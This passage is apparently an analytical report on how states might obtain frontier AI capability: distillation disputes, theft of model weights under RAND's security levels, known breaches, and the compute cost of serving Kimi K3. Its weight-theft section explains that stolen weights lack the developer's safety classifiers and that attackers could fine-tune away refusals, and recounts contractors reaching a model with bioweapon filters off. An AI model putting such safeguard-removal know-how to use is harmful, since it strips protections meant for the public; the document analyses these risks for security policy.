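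The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that Z.ai allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the data it obtained by distillation. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying that Beijing directed them. A list of the models each company queried supports the charge that the companies distilled, but showing that distillation is the core of their work would require a comparison with what they achieve without it.

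None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day, and National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* translates the statement in full. The ministry called the charges baseless, described distillation as a neutral technique that helps developing countries, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman attributed China's progress to self-reliance.

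The Commerce Ministry also accused Washington of double standards, since American companies distil Chinese models. Thinking Machines, for example, used answers from Kimi K2.5 to start the fine-tuning of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The dispute is about permission rather than technique, since Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5 for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. Beijing has been a little more flexible in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters.

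### How much distillation transfers

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Making training three times cheaper for everyone would leave that gap unchanged. A catch-up method therefore matters only if it helps developers with little compute much more than those with a lot.

Epoch AI doubts that clever research helps followers more than leaders, because testing new ideas takes compute and richer companies can also pay for the best researchers. Copying published ideas does not clearly favor followers either, since the leaders read their rivals' papers too. Distillation is the most promising way for followers to gain ground because they can learn from a model that they could not have afforded to train. But Lambert notes that the leading companies generate training data with internal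 models that they never release, so they have strong teachers too.

Epoch AI's evidence on the size of the gain comes partly from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models. The table gives their scores in per cent. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests science. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
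|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter student scores about the same as the 32-billion one on MATH, but 17 points lower on AIME and 13 points lower on GPQA. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the initial training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH, so an average of the two would mean little. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. It bases this on broader comparisons such as Olmo 3, which needed a sixth of the training tokens with distillation as one of several methods.

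Controlled experiments show that much of the benefit of training on another model's answers comes from the teacher's reasoning. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a three-billion-parameter Llama model learned from GPT, Claude and Gemini. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it scored 3.4 per cent after training on questions and final answers alone, and between 52 and 55 per cent after training on the teachers' reasoning. On the harder MATH problems, the reasoning helped much less, with scores of 12 to 16 per cent against 11 for final answers alone. *DistillGuard* (2026) tried nine defences against distillation on three tests, using a seven-billion-parameter model that learned from a larger one of the same family. Of the 27 combinations, only removing the teacher's reasoning on a mathematics test made a substantial difference, cutting the effectiveness of distillation to 46 per cent of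 its undefended level.

These students are hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and weak students have more to gain from a good teacher. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as open models improve. Early fine-tuning on another model's answers once produced large gains, but developers now get more of a model's final performance from reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation remains most useful when a model enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead. Even then, a developer has much more work to do to reach the level of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

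A distilled model is also not necessarily worse than its teacher. The April memo claimed that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) disputes this in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. In CAISI's later tests, the next version, GLM-5.2, was far behind GPT-5.5 on hacking, which makes his example look weak. Lambert gives a stronger example, Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model, which was for a time better than the larger Opus even though he thinks it learned from Opus checkpoints.

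A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The evidence fits the second account better. The several-fold saving that Epoch AI estimates explains only part of the eightyfold difference in compute between Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4, and that guess is probably too high if reinforcement learning now contributes most of the improvement. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much any one campaign improved a model.

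### What a cut-off would do to downloaders

If American companies stopped Chinese developers from training on their models' answers, weights that states had already downloaded would still work, but the next generation of open models would arrive later or be weaker. To estimate the delay roughly, suppose distillation saves a developer two thirds of its compute. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a rate of algorithmic progress that halves the compute needed every eight months. At that rate, better methods would take about thirteen months to make up the loss. If the developer's computing power also grew as fast as the world's, 3.3 times a year, the delay would be about six months. Either delay would add to the average four-month lag that Epoch AI measured this year.

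Both figures are probably too high, because Chinese developers could partly replace closed models if they were cut off from them. The Zyphra developer suspects that Chinese developers distil mainly because it is cheaper than paying experts to write examples, and sees no shortage of such experts in China. Open models can also serve as teachers, and Lambert reports that the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model. But no open model can teach a skill that only closed models have, so a cut-off would delay new abilities more than routine ones.

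It would also affect some publishers more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent companies distil because they need good data, while developers inside large technology groups can get it from their parent companies' users. Moonshot and Z.ai, which publish some of the strongest open weights, are independent. Alibaba has plenty of data of its own but has kept Qwen3-Max closed.

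Providers are unlikely to stop distillation completely while they still sell access to their best models. The agencies advise them to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, but *DistillGuard* found that no strength of alteration consistently harmed the model trained on those answers. Hiding the reasoning worked better, at least for mathematics. The surest method is to withhold the strongest models from general sale, but Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling access to its models for long. If they did, a state that depends on foreign AI would lose its subscription, and the next model it distilled would be somewhat worse.

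Such a state could still distil a model itself, using an open model as the teacher. Alibaba's researchers have used GPT-4 to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models. A ministry could do the same in its own language with Kimi K3, and because it would have the weights, it could train the student on the probabilities Kimi K3 assigns to every possible next token. The smaller model would be cheaper to run than Kimi K3 but have a narrower range of abilities, and the ministry would need staff who could tell which abilities it had lost.

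## The theft of model weights

Distillation recovers only part of a closed model's behaviour, and open weights reach the public months after closed models of similar ability. A state that steals a closed model's weights avoids both limits because it has the same file as the developer. To get that file, it has to breach the developer's security or get help from an insider.

### What a thief gains over a downloader

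The most obvious gain from stealing a current closed model is time. Government testers put the best open models of 2026 four to eight months behind closed ones, so the theft would save a state roughly that long a wait. The time saved matters most where open models are weakest, such as on long hacking tasks.

An unreleased model could save more. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed a model more capable than its Mythos 5. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that such internal models are the real target, above all those that help with AI research. Banerjee agrees in *Why Steal Model Weights?* and imagines a lagging country speeding up its research by stealing a model that makes its developer's research five times faster.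 But the country would need accelerators to test the extra ideas, so the theft would help China far more than a state with no cluster. That state would get a better tool for analysis, programming or hacking but would still have no research programme.

A thief also escapes most of the developer's restrictions. Developers train a model to refuse some requests, and they also run classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The weights include the effects of the training but not the classifiers. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) points out that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic reserves Mythos 5 for invited users and offers Fable 5 more widely, with more classifiers, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5 too. The stolen model would still refuse some requests, but Banerjee expects attackers to remove that behaviour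 by fine-tuning.

If a model's weights were stolen, the developer could not see what the thief does with the copy or switch it off. Unauthorised access is much easier to end when the model stays on the developer's servers, as an incident in April 2026 shows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, apparently describing the same incident, reports that the group used information from a breach at a supplier, Mercor.

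Banerjee doubts, however, that stolen weights would earn much money. A thief selling public access would have fewer accelerators than the original developer and could not match its prices. Other states might pay more than $100 million for a copy, but open models a few months behind the frontier lower that price. Stolen weights would also be worth less to a compute-poor state that mainly wants routine office work done, because Kimi K3 already offers most of what it needs, legally and without risking a diplomatic crisis.

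### What the file lacks

RAND (2024), an American research institute, lists only two other things that someone with a model's weights needs to misuse it. One is computing power for inference, which RAND priced at the time at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the model's architecture, the arrangement of the calculations that use the weights. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is a small amount of information that many engineers have to know. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights.

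A ministry that wants hundreds of officials to use a model every day also needs serving software, which spreads the weights over many accelerators and handles many requests at once. Moonshot published some of its infrastructure along with Kimi K3, and people who download the model can ask others who run it for help. A thief has to write serving software, or adapt public software whose developers have never seen the stolen model, without asking anyone for help.

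The programs that let a model search files, run code and check its own results are also separate from the weights. They can make a large difference, as when A Security's own software helped open models match closed ones at finding flaws. A thief who took only the weights would have to rebuild these programs, and might at first get worse results than a paying customer.

The biggest thing missing from stolen weights is the knowledge needed to build the next model. Banerjee thinks that stolen weights reveal the architecture and little else. One of his readers replied that they might also reveal part of the training data. Even so, the thief would not learn how the developer prepared its data or in what order it trained. Banerjee allows that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might repeat trade secrets when prompted, but the same reader doubted that current models have been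 trained on such documents.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, is the usual reference for judging how well a developer protects its weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, from amateurs to the best state agencies working on a top priority.

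RAND collected 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords. The other five cover eavesdropping, physical access, suppliers, weaknesses specific to AI systems, and people, whom an attacker might bribe or blackmail. The list includes distillation because RAND counts imitating a model as a threat alongside theft.

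For each vector, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed against an average technology company. Eight of the 38 vectors were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. The experts largely agreed about weak attackers and about the danger from a company's own employees. They disagreed much more about what leading states can do, which matters most here.

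Each security level is the protection needed to stop the corresponding class of attacker, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs, multifactor login |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
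| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that hinders copying, searches for hidden devices |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Purpose-built, isolated facilities |

The limits at level 4 work because model files are large. A connection that hardware restricts to one megabyte a second could still carry about 250,000 tokens of answers a second, but copying the 2.8 terabytes of Kimi K3 through it would take 32 days, which gives the defender time to notice.

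A state can have skilled hackers without owning many accelerators. The fourth class includes many intelligence agencies, some of which serve states that could never train a frontier model. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. Anthropic spent more than ten times the upper figure on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. RAND notes that a state can reuse its hacking capabilities, so attacking one more target costs far less than building those capabilities did.

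RAND's benchmarks rest on expert judgement, and RAND presents them as guidance rather than a standard. They also reflect conditions in 2024. RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially, and AI models have since become much better at hacking.

Building to the highest level of security now looks technically possible, at least for running a finished model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities with strictly separate systems connected by data diodes, which physically carry data in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as specified. RAND says developers could build such centres today with proven technology, and recommends starting on detailed design and prototypes. The centres would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends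 them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would protect only the copies inside them. Developers also keep weights where they train, study and modify models, and a thief would look for the least protected copy.

### Stealing weights and stealing insights

Spies can also steal algorithmic insights, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance roughly threefold a year, so a developer that stole a year's worth of a leader's insights could train an equivalent model with about a third of the compute.

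This saving applies to every later model, so a state that already trains large models probably gains more from stealing insights than weights. Stolen weights are more useful to a state with little compute, because they let it skip training. Even at a third of the cost, a training run needs a cluster and a team that such a state does not have.

Insights are also harder to guard than weights. They are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a spy can pick some of them up from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence and other non-hacking threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

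Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, so that each person and computer system holds only the knowledge it needs. They set out five insight security levels that match the five classes of attacker. The first two are good ordinary practice, and the third adds formal classification and a programme against insider threats. At the top two levels, companies might have to isolate their research facilities and restrict their researchers' travel and communication, perhaps with government help. Each company decides which insights justify such measures. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

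### Where the developers stand

The leading developers do not claim that they can protect their model weights from a determined state. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protection with Claude Opus 4, aimed at non-state attackers. In its August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged that its security was still insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers. It added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

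On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. Reuters attributed this placement to two unnamed people and said it could not verify the claim (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that neither was fully at level 3 (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*).

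Gupta concludes that the present defences can deter criminals but perhaps not states. If Rosen is right, they may not deter criminals either, since RAND designed level 3 to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. A company below level 3 has weaknesses that a hostile state could exploit without using its best hackers.

Rosen said that to reach a higher level of security, the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access, all of which could slow the development of new models. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to a November 2026 Reuters investigation of OpenAI carried by The Indian Express. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security, and one person familiar with the company said it moved a quarter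 of its production engineers to that work in August.

### Known cases, charges and claims

Very few leaks of model weights are publicly known. RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The sources it cites describe the leaks of a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither case suggests that a state was involved.

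The best-documented theft from a frontier developer involved data-centre technology rather than model weights. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology. Prosecutors initially said he had taken the building blocks of Google's supercomputing data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With AI Tech Theft for Chinese Firms* (2024). They did not then allege that he had passed specific data to the two Chinese companies he was secretly working for. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, reports that he gave the material to China. Such plans would help a country that builds large clusters but would be nearly useless to one that cannot afford them.

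Outsiders have also broken into the developers' systems. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI, which says the intruder reached only chat channels open to all its staff. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to get into OpenAI employees' accounts and some internal systems, including the store that holds most of the company's code. OpenAI says the store does not contain the weights. The start-up Cathedral Systems said in October that it had entered Anthropic's systems and reached channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records. Hacktron and Cathedral made their break-ins public, which a state would have no reason to do. Neither reported reaching weights, so these cases mainly show that insights are exposed.

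The case that drew the most attention in 2026 began on 30 September, when OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, behind a television in a San Francisco conference room. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, on 9 October. Prosecutors allege that he had searched for executives' whereabouts and that a chatbot account linked to his wife contained questions about building and hiding such a device. Reuters reported that he was also often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted to hire him for a new AI company in Saudi Arabia.

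He is charged with illegally intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) reports that his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and stressed that prosecutors have not accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* adds that the authorities have not publicly established any foreign government's involvement. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had taken weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). A hidden microphone could have picked up insights, but not weights.

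The remaining evidence consists of claims by people who worked at the companies or sell services to them. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had warned for years that foreign governments could easily obtain sensitive information about its technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was a researcher at the company in 2023, gave an internal memo that year the title "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". OpenAI now says it stores its most sensitive work separately, with strict access controls, and regularly reviews the security of its internal tools.

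Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, went further, saying on a podcast that he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, which quotes him, reports no evidence for the figure. The head of a firm that sells security assessments told the Wall Street Journal that for every spy a company catches there are half a dozen more, but he has a commercial interest in that belief. The testimony about loose controls is more useful, because it comes from several people with direct experience and fits the companies' position on RAND's scale. It shows that a theft was possible, though none of these people says that one took place.

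### What the silence is worth

The lack of a public case might seem to show that no state has stolen frontier weights. How far it does depends on how likely a theft would be to become known. Let p be the probability that a state has succeeded, judged before looking at the public record, and s the probability that a successful theft would have stayed secret. After a period without any reported case, the probability of a theft becomes

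ps / (ps + 1 − p).

Suppose the probability that a theft has happened, before considering the lack of public reports, is 30 per cent. The lack of reports only lowers it to 26 per cent if four in five thefts would stay secret, but lowers it to 8 per cent if one in five would.

There are good reasons to think that s is high. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most ambitious state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. The thief also has reason to keep quiet because, as Banerjee points out, exposure would harm it diplomatically and the victim would tighten its security, which might take away the thief's only chance to steal the next model. If the thief offered the model to the public, the developer could identify it, for instance by entering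 a secret phrase that it had trained the model to answer in a particular way. A ministry that used the model only internally would avoid this test. The victim may not know of the theft, or may prefer not to announce it, particularly if it plans to sell shares.

The same formula also implies that a lack of known cases cannot count as a sign of hidden theft, because silence never raises the probability of theft, however secretive states are. The estimate therefore has to rest mainly on p, which depends on how much states want the weights and how well developers protect them.

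The behaviour of Chinese companies also suggests, though weakly, that they did not have the current American weights as of mid-2026. If MiniMax had held Claude's weights, it would hardly have needed to question Claude through fraudulent accounts on the scale that Anthropic described. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also did much worse at hacking than the American models, and a company with a stolen copy to learn from could probably have done better. This is much weaker evidence about the Chinese intelligence services, which might keep a stolen model for their own use and never share it with a company that publishes its work.

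## The computing power needed to run a copied model

Stolen weights and published weights need the same hardware. The operator has to fit the weights into the fast memory of accelerators, produce tokens quickly enough, and divide those tokens among the people and programs using the model. The requirements for each step can be calculated with a short formula. For Kimi K3, these formulas imply that almost any ministry could afford to run a single copy, while a service for a whole government would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

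### Fitting the model into memory

A system that runs a model needs memory of

M = P × b + U × k,

where P is the number of parameters, b the number of bytes per parameter, U the number of requests the system handles at once, and k the working memory for each request. Developers can choose b. A parameter takes one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits, which rounds it more coarsely. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters therefore take 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Nvidia's H200, an older data-centre accelerator, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them would just hold an 8-bit version and 10 a 4-bit version, with almost no room left for users.

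Moonshot published the model at 4 bits. Its launch page, *Kimi K3* (2026), explains that the company trained the model for this format from the fine-tuning stage onwards, so an 8-bit copy would take twice the memory for little or no gain. The files total 1.56 terabytes, slightly more than the formula gives, because the format also stores scaling factors for small groups of weights and some parts of the model probably keep a higher precision. The download takes about three and a half hours on the ministry's one-gigabit line, rather than the six implied by one byte per parameter. Holding the model in memory takes 12 H200s, but manufacturers usually sell them in servers of eight, so in practice it takes 16.

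The second term, working memory, grows with the length of the conversation. To write each new token, a model uses intermediate results for all the earlier ones, which the software keeps in what engineers call the KV cache. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* puts the cache at 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token request to Kimi K2.6, K3's predecessor with one trillion parameters. At that rate, an agent with 128,000 tokens of context would need 4.5 gigabytes, and a thousand such agents would need 4.5 terabytes, about three times the size of K3's weights. K3 needs less memory because, according to Lambda, a cloud company that rents out accelerators, 69 of its 93 layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache.

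A small system quickly runs out of memory. One user of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, ran Kimi K3 on 16 H200 chips and reported that the weights took 103 of the 141 gigabytes on each chip. The memory set aside for conversations could hold about 309,000 tokens across all users, less than a third of what K3 can accept in a single request.

Newer chips have more memory. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, puts the minimum at eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or 16 of the older B200s. Eight B200s have slightly too little memory for the model's files. Thunder Compute, another company that rents out chips, writes that no single server can hold the model, which is true of B200 servers but not of B300 servers.

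Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators linked into one unit because of the model's design. Most of K3's parameters are in 896 blocks called experts, and the model uses only 16 of them for any one token. Lambda estimates that each token uses about 104 billion parameters, under 4 per cent of the total. The rest still have to be in memory because the next token may need different experts. The experts are spread over many chips, so the chips have to exchange data constantly.

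*Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated 192 ways of arranging and connecting the chips for Kimi K3. Communication took 89 per cent of the running time on average, and the slowest arrangement took almost 16 times as long as the fastest. Measurements on real hardware show a smaller penalty for ordinary connections. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, found in its ranking *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026) that racks of 72 linked GB300 chips delivered 32 per cent more tokens per chip than B300s, closely related chips in ordinary servers.

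### How fast a chip produces tokens

The speed of the whole system is

T = N × r,

where N is the number of accelerators and r the number of tokens each one handles per second. N is easy to count. The value of r can vary a hundredfold for the same chip, mainly because it depends on how many people use the system at once.

Epoch AI's analysis of Kimi K2.6 shows why. Suppose a linked rack of 72 GB200 chips writes answers of 1,000 tokens each for B users, who have each sent 8,000 tokens. The time it spends moving data while writing the answers, in milliseconds, is about

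t = 868 + 0.5 × B.

The 868 milliseconds is the time it takes to read the model's 500 gigabytes of weights from memory 1,000 times, once for each token of the answer. All users share these reads, so each additional user adds only half a millisecond, the time it takes to read that user's stored conversation. A single user therefore gets 1,000 tokens in 0.87 seconds, and 800 users together get 800,000 tokens in under 1.3 seconds. Above roughly 870 users, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and adding users only slows everyone down. With requests of 25,000 tokens, this happens at about 130 users.

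These times assume that chips run at their full rated speeds. When Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 real runs of Kimi K2.5, it found that the chips reached about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed. Even after this correction, a ministry with three officials online pays many times more per answer than one with 300, because its chips read the model's weights just as often.

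The table gives early measurements for Kimi K3 from vLLM (the GB300s), the Hugging Face user (the H200s) and Lambda (the B200s). The figures include only the tokens that the model generates.

| Hardware | Requests at once | Tokens per second | Per request | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB300 | 1 | 111 | 111 | 14 |
| 16 H200 | 1 | 17 | 17 | 1 |
| 16 H200 | 54 | 147 | 2.7 | 9 |
| 16 B200 | 32 | 298 | 9.3 | 19 |

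The rows are not strictly comparable, because the testers used different software and requests of different lengths. The H200 does badly partly because it lacks circuits for K3's 4-bit format and must convert the weights while running. With 54 requests at once, a typical answer of 512 tokens took a minute, and part of every K3 answer is reasoning that comes before the final reply.

Software can raise these figures substantially. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than generating a single token. vLLM reports that this raised the speed for one user on eight GB300s from 111 to 331 tokens per second. The small model is free to download.

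SemiAnalysis reports much higher throughput than Lambda, at 8,047 tokens per second for each GB300 and 3,976 for each B200, with every user receiving 50 tokens per second. Lambda's B200s processed 93 each when input is also counted, less than a fortieth as many. Much of the difference comes from the workload. SemiAnalysis imitates coding agents, which send their whole conversation again at every step. The software reuses stored results for the part it has already processed, so those tokens are counted but need almost no computation. Moonshot reports that more than 90 per cent of the input in its own coding traffic is reused. Lambda sent random text, which leaves nothing to reuse. It also published a basic recipe for two servers, whereas SemiAnalysis looks for the best settings on each platform. An inexperienced operator is likely to get results closer to Lambda's at first.

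### From tokens to agents

The number of agents that can work at the same time is

A = T / a,

where a is the number of tokens one agent uses per second. Few organisations publish anything from which to estimate a. Anthropic is an exception. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and that its monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If both figures cover the same agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds.

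If an agent sends 128,000 tokens of context and writes 1,000 for each decision, the heaviest pattern that Epoch AI considers, it uses about 1,600 tokens per second, of which only 12 or 13 are newly written. At SemiAnalysis' rate, one GB300 can run five such agents, so a thousand agents need 200 chips. Lambda's recipe, which handles 32 requests on 16 B200s, would need about 500 chips for a thousand agents, each with a much shorter context. The assumed number of tokens per decision could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and the chip counts would then be wrong by the same factor.

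SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* estimates that a B300 costs a very large cloud company that owns it $2.26 an hour, and a GB300 $2.31. The next table applies those rates around the clock for a year. Its last two rows are for a hypothetical state with 200,000 officials who use the model during an eight-hour day. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 24 million each per day. The heavy case assumes that each official uses as many tokens as a Meta employee, and the light case a tenth as many.

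| Installation | Accelerators | Owner's cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One server with one copy of K3 | 8 B300 | $0.16 million |
| One linked rack | 72 GB300 | $1.5 million |
| 1,000 agents | 200 GB300 | $4 million |
| 30,000 agents | 6,000 GB300 | $120 million |
| 200,000 officials, light use | 2,000 GB300 | $41 million |
| 200,000 officials, heavy use | 20,000 GB300 | $410 million |

A ministry would pay more than these rates, since it would buy few chips and might leave them idle at night. It would also have to pay much of the cost up front. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 6,000 chips need 12 megawatts. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt for a data centre, that capacity would cost about $460 million. The cost of the light service for 200,000 officials is consistent with the tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars that Woodward and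 Rogoyski allow for serving government and critical industries.

The cost of running a model is nearly zero per token, but the total cost is not. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a million tokens, mostly reused input, at eight cents on GB300s. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, claims that inference costs are approaching zero, but also expects inference to become the main continuing cost of AI once weights are free. Cheaper tokens also tend to increase use. *Open Weights, Many Winners*, from the investors' newsletter Aspiring for Intelligence, quotes the head of the hosting company Fireworks as saying that a tenfold fall in cost brings a hundredfold rise in usage. That ratio is probably too high, since she has a commercial interest in promoting hosting.

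### What one intrusion costs

Some uses need very little of this capacity. In its study of open models and hacking, AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On shorter tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI based these figures on the prices that each model's developer advertises, but it ran the open models with other hosts, so the actual computing costs may have been different.

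GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro have a low price per run, but their runs typically stalled. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in its ten attempts for UK AISI / CAISI, so its cost is more useful to estimate. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for reused input, $3 for new input and $15 for output. If 1 per cent of the 100 million tokens are output and 90 per cent of the input is reused, a run costs about $70. On a state's own GB300s, at eight cents per million tokens, it would cost about $8.

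Ten attempts would then cost $700 at Moonshot's prices or $80 on the state's own chips. If the true success rate is one in ten, ten attempts have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one success, but that rate is based on a single success and is very uncertain. One server with eight B300s could run all ten attempts at once and finish within a day. Running 30,000 agents for a day would cost about $330,000 and occupy 750 times as many chips.

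### Uses that need few copies and uses that need many

An intrusion and much planning work need few copies of a model because their value lies in one good result. A general staff using a model to criticise a war plan, or a finance ministry seeking alternatives for a budget, has perhaps a few dozen people asking questions, and one or two servers can answer them. The staff would notice the slowness more than the cost. On the 16 H200s in the first table, 54 people asking at once would each wait about a minute for a one-page answer.

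Document analysis needs more computing but can usually wait. Lambda's test closely resembles this work, with requests of about 8,000 tokens in and 2,000 out, roughly a long report and a detailed summary. Sixteen rented B200s processed about 12,600 requests a day, so an archive of a million documents would take them about 80 days. Finishing in one day, as a government might need to in a crisis, would take about 1,300 chips. A deadline can therefore turn a job for two servers into one for a large data centre, and a state that plans only for normal times will be short of chips when it is least able to buy more.

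Other uses are valuable only in bulk. A model that handles fifty benefit claims a day is little help to an agency that receives thousands. Watching all of a country's government networks for intruders requires the model to process tokens from every network continuously. Attacking thousands of foreign companies at once takes thousands of times as much computing power as one intrusion, even if each attack needs little. Software development at Anthropic's scale is another example, because the company gains from the amount of work its agents finish, and a rival running the same weights on one server would finish very little of it.

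This difference limits what a state gains by stealing a model. With a stolen frontier model and 16 chips, it can get answers as good as the original developer's, but only for a few tasks at a time. That may be enough for an intelligence service. A state that wants to change how its economy or army works also needs the other 99 per cent of the hardware, which it cannot copy.

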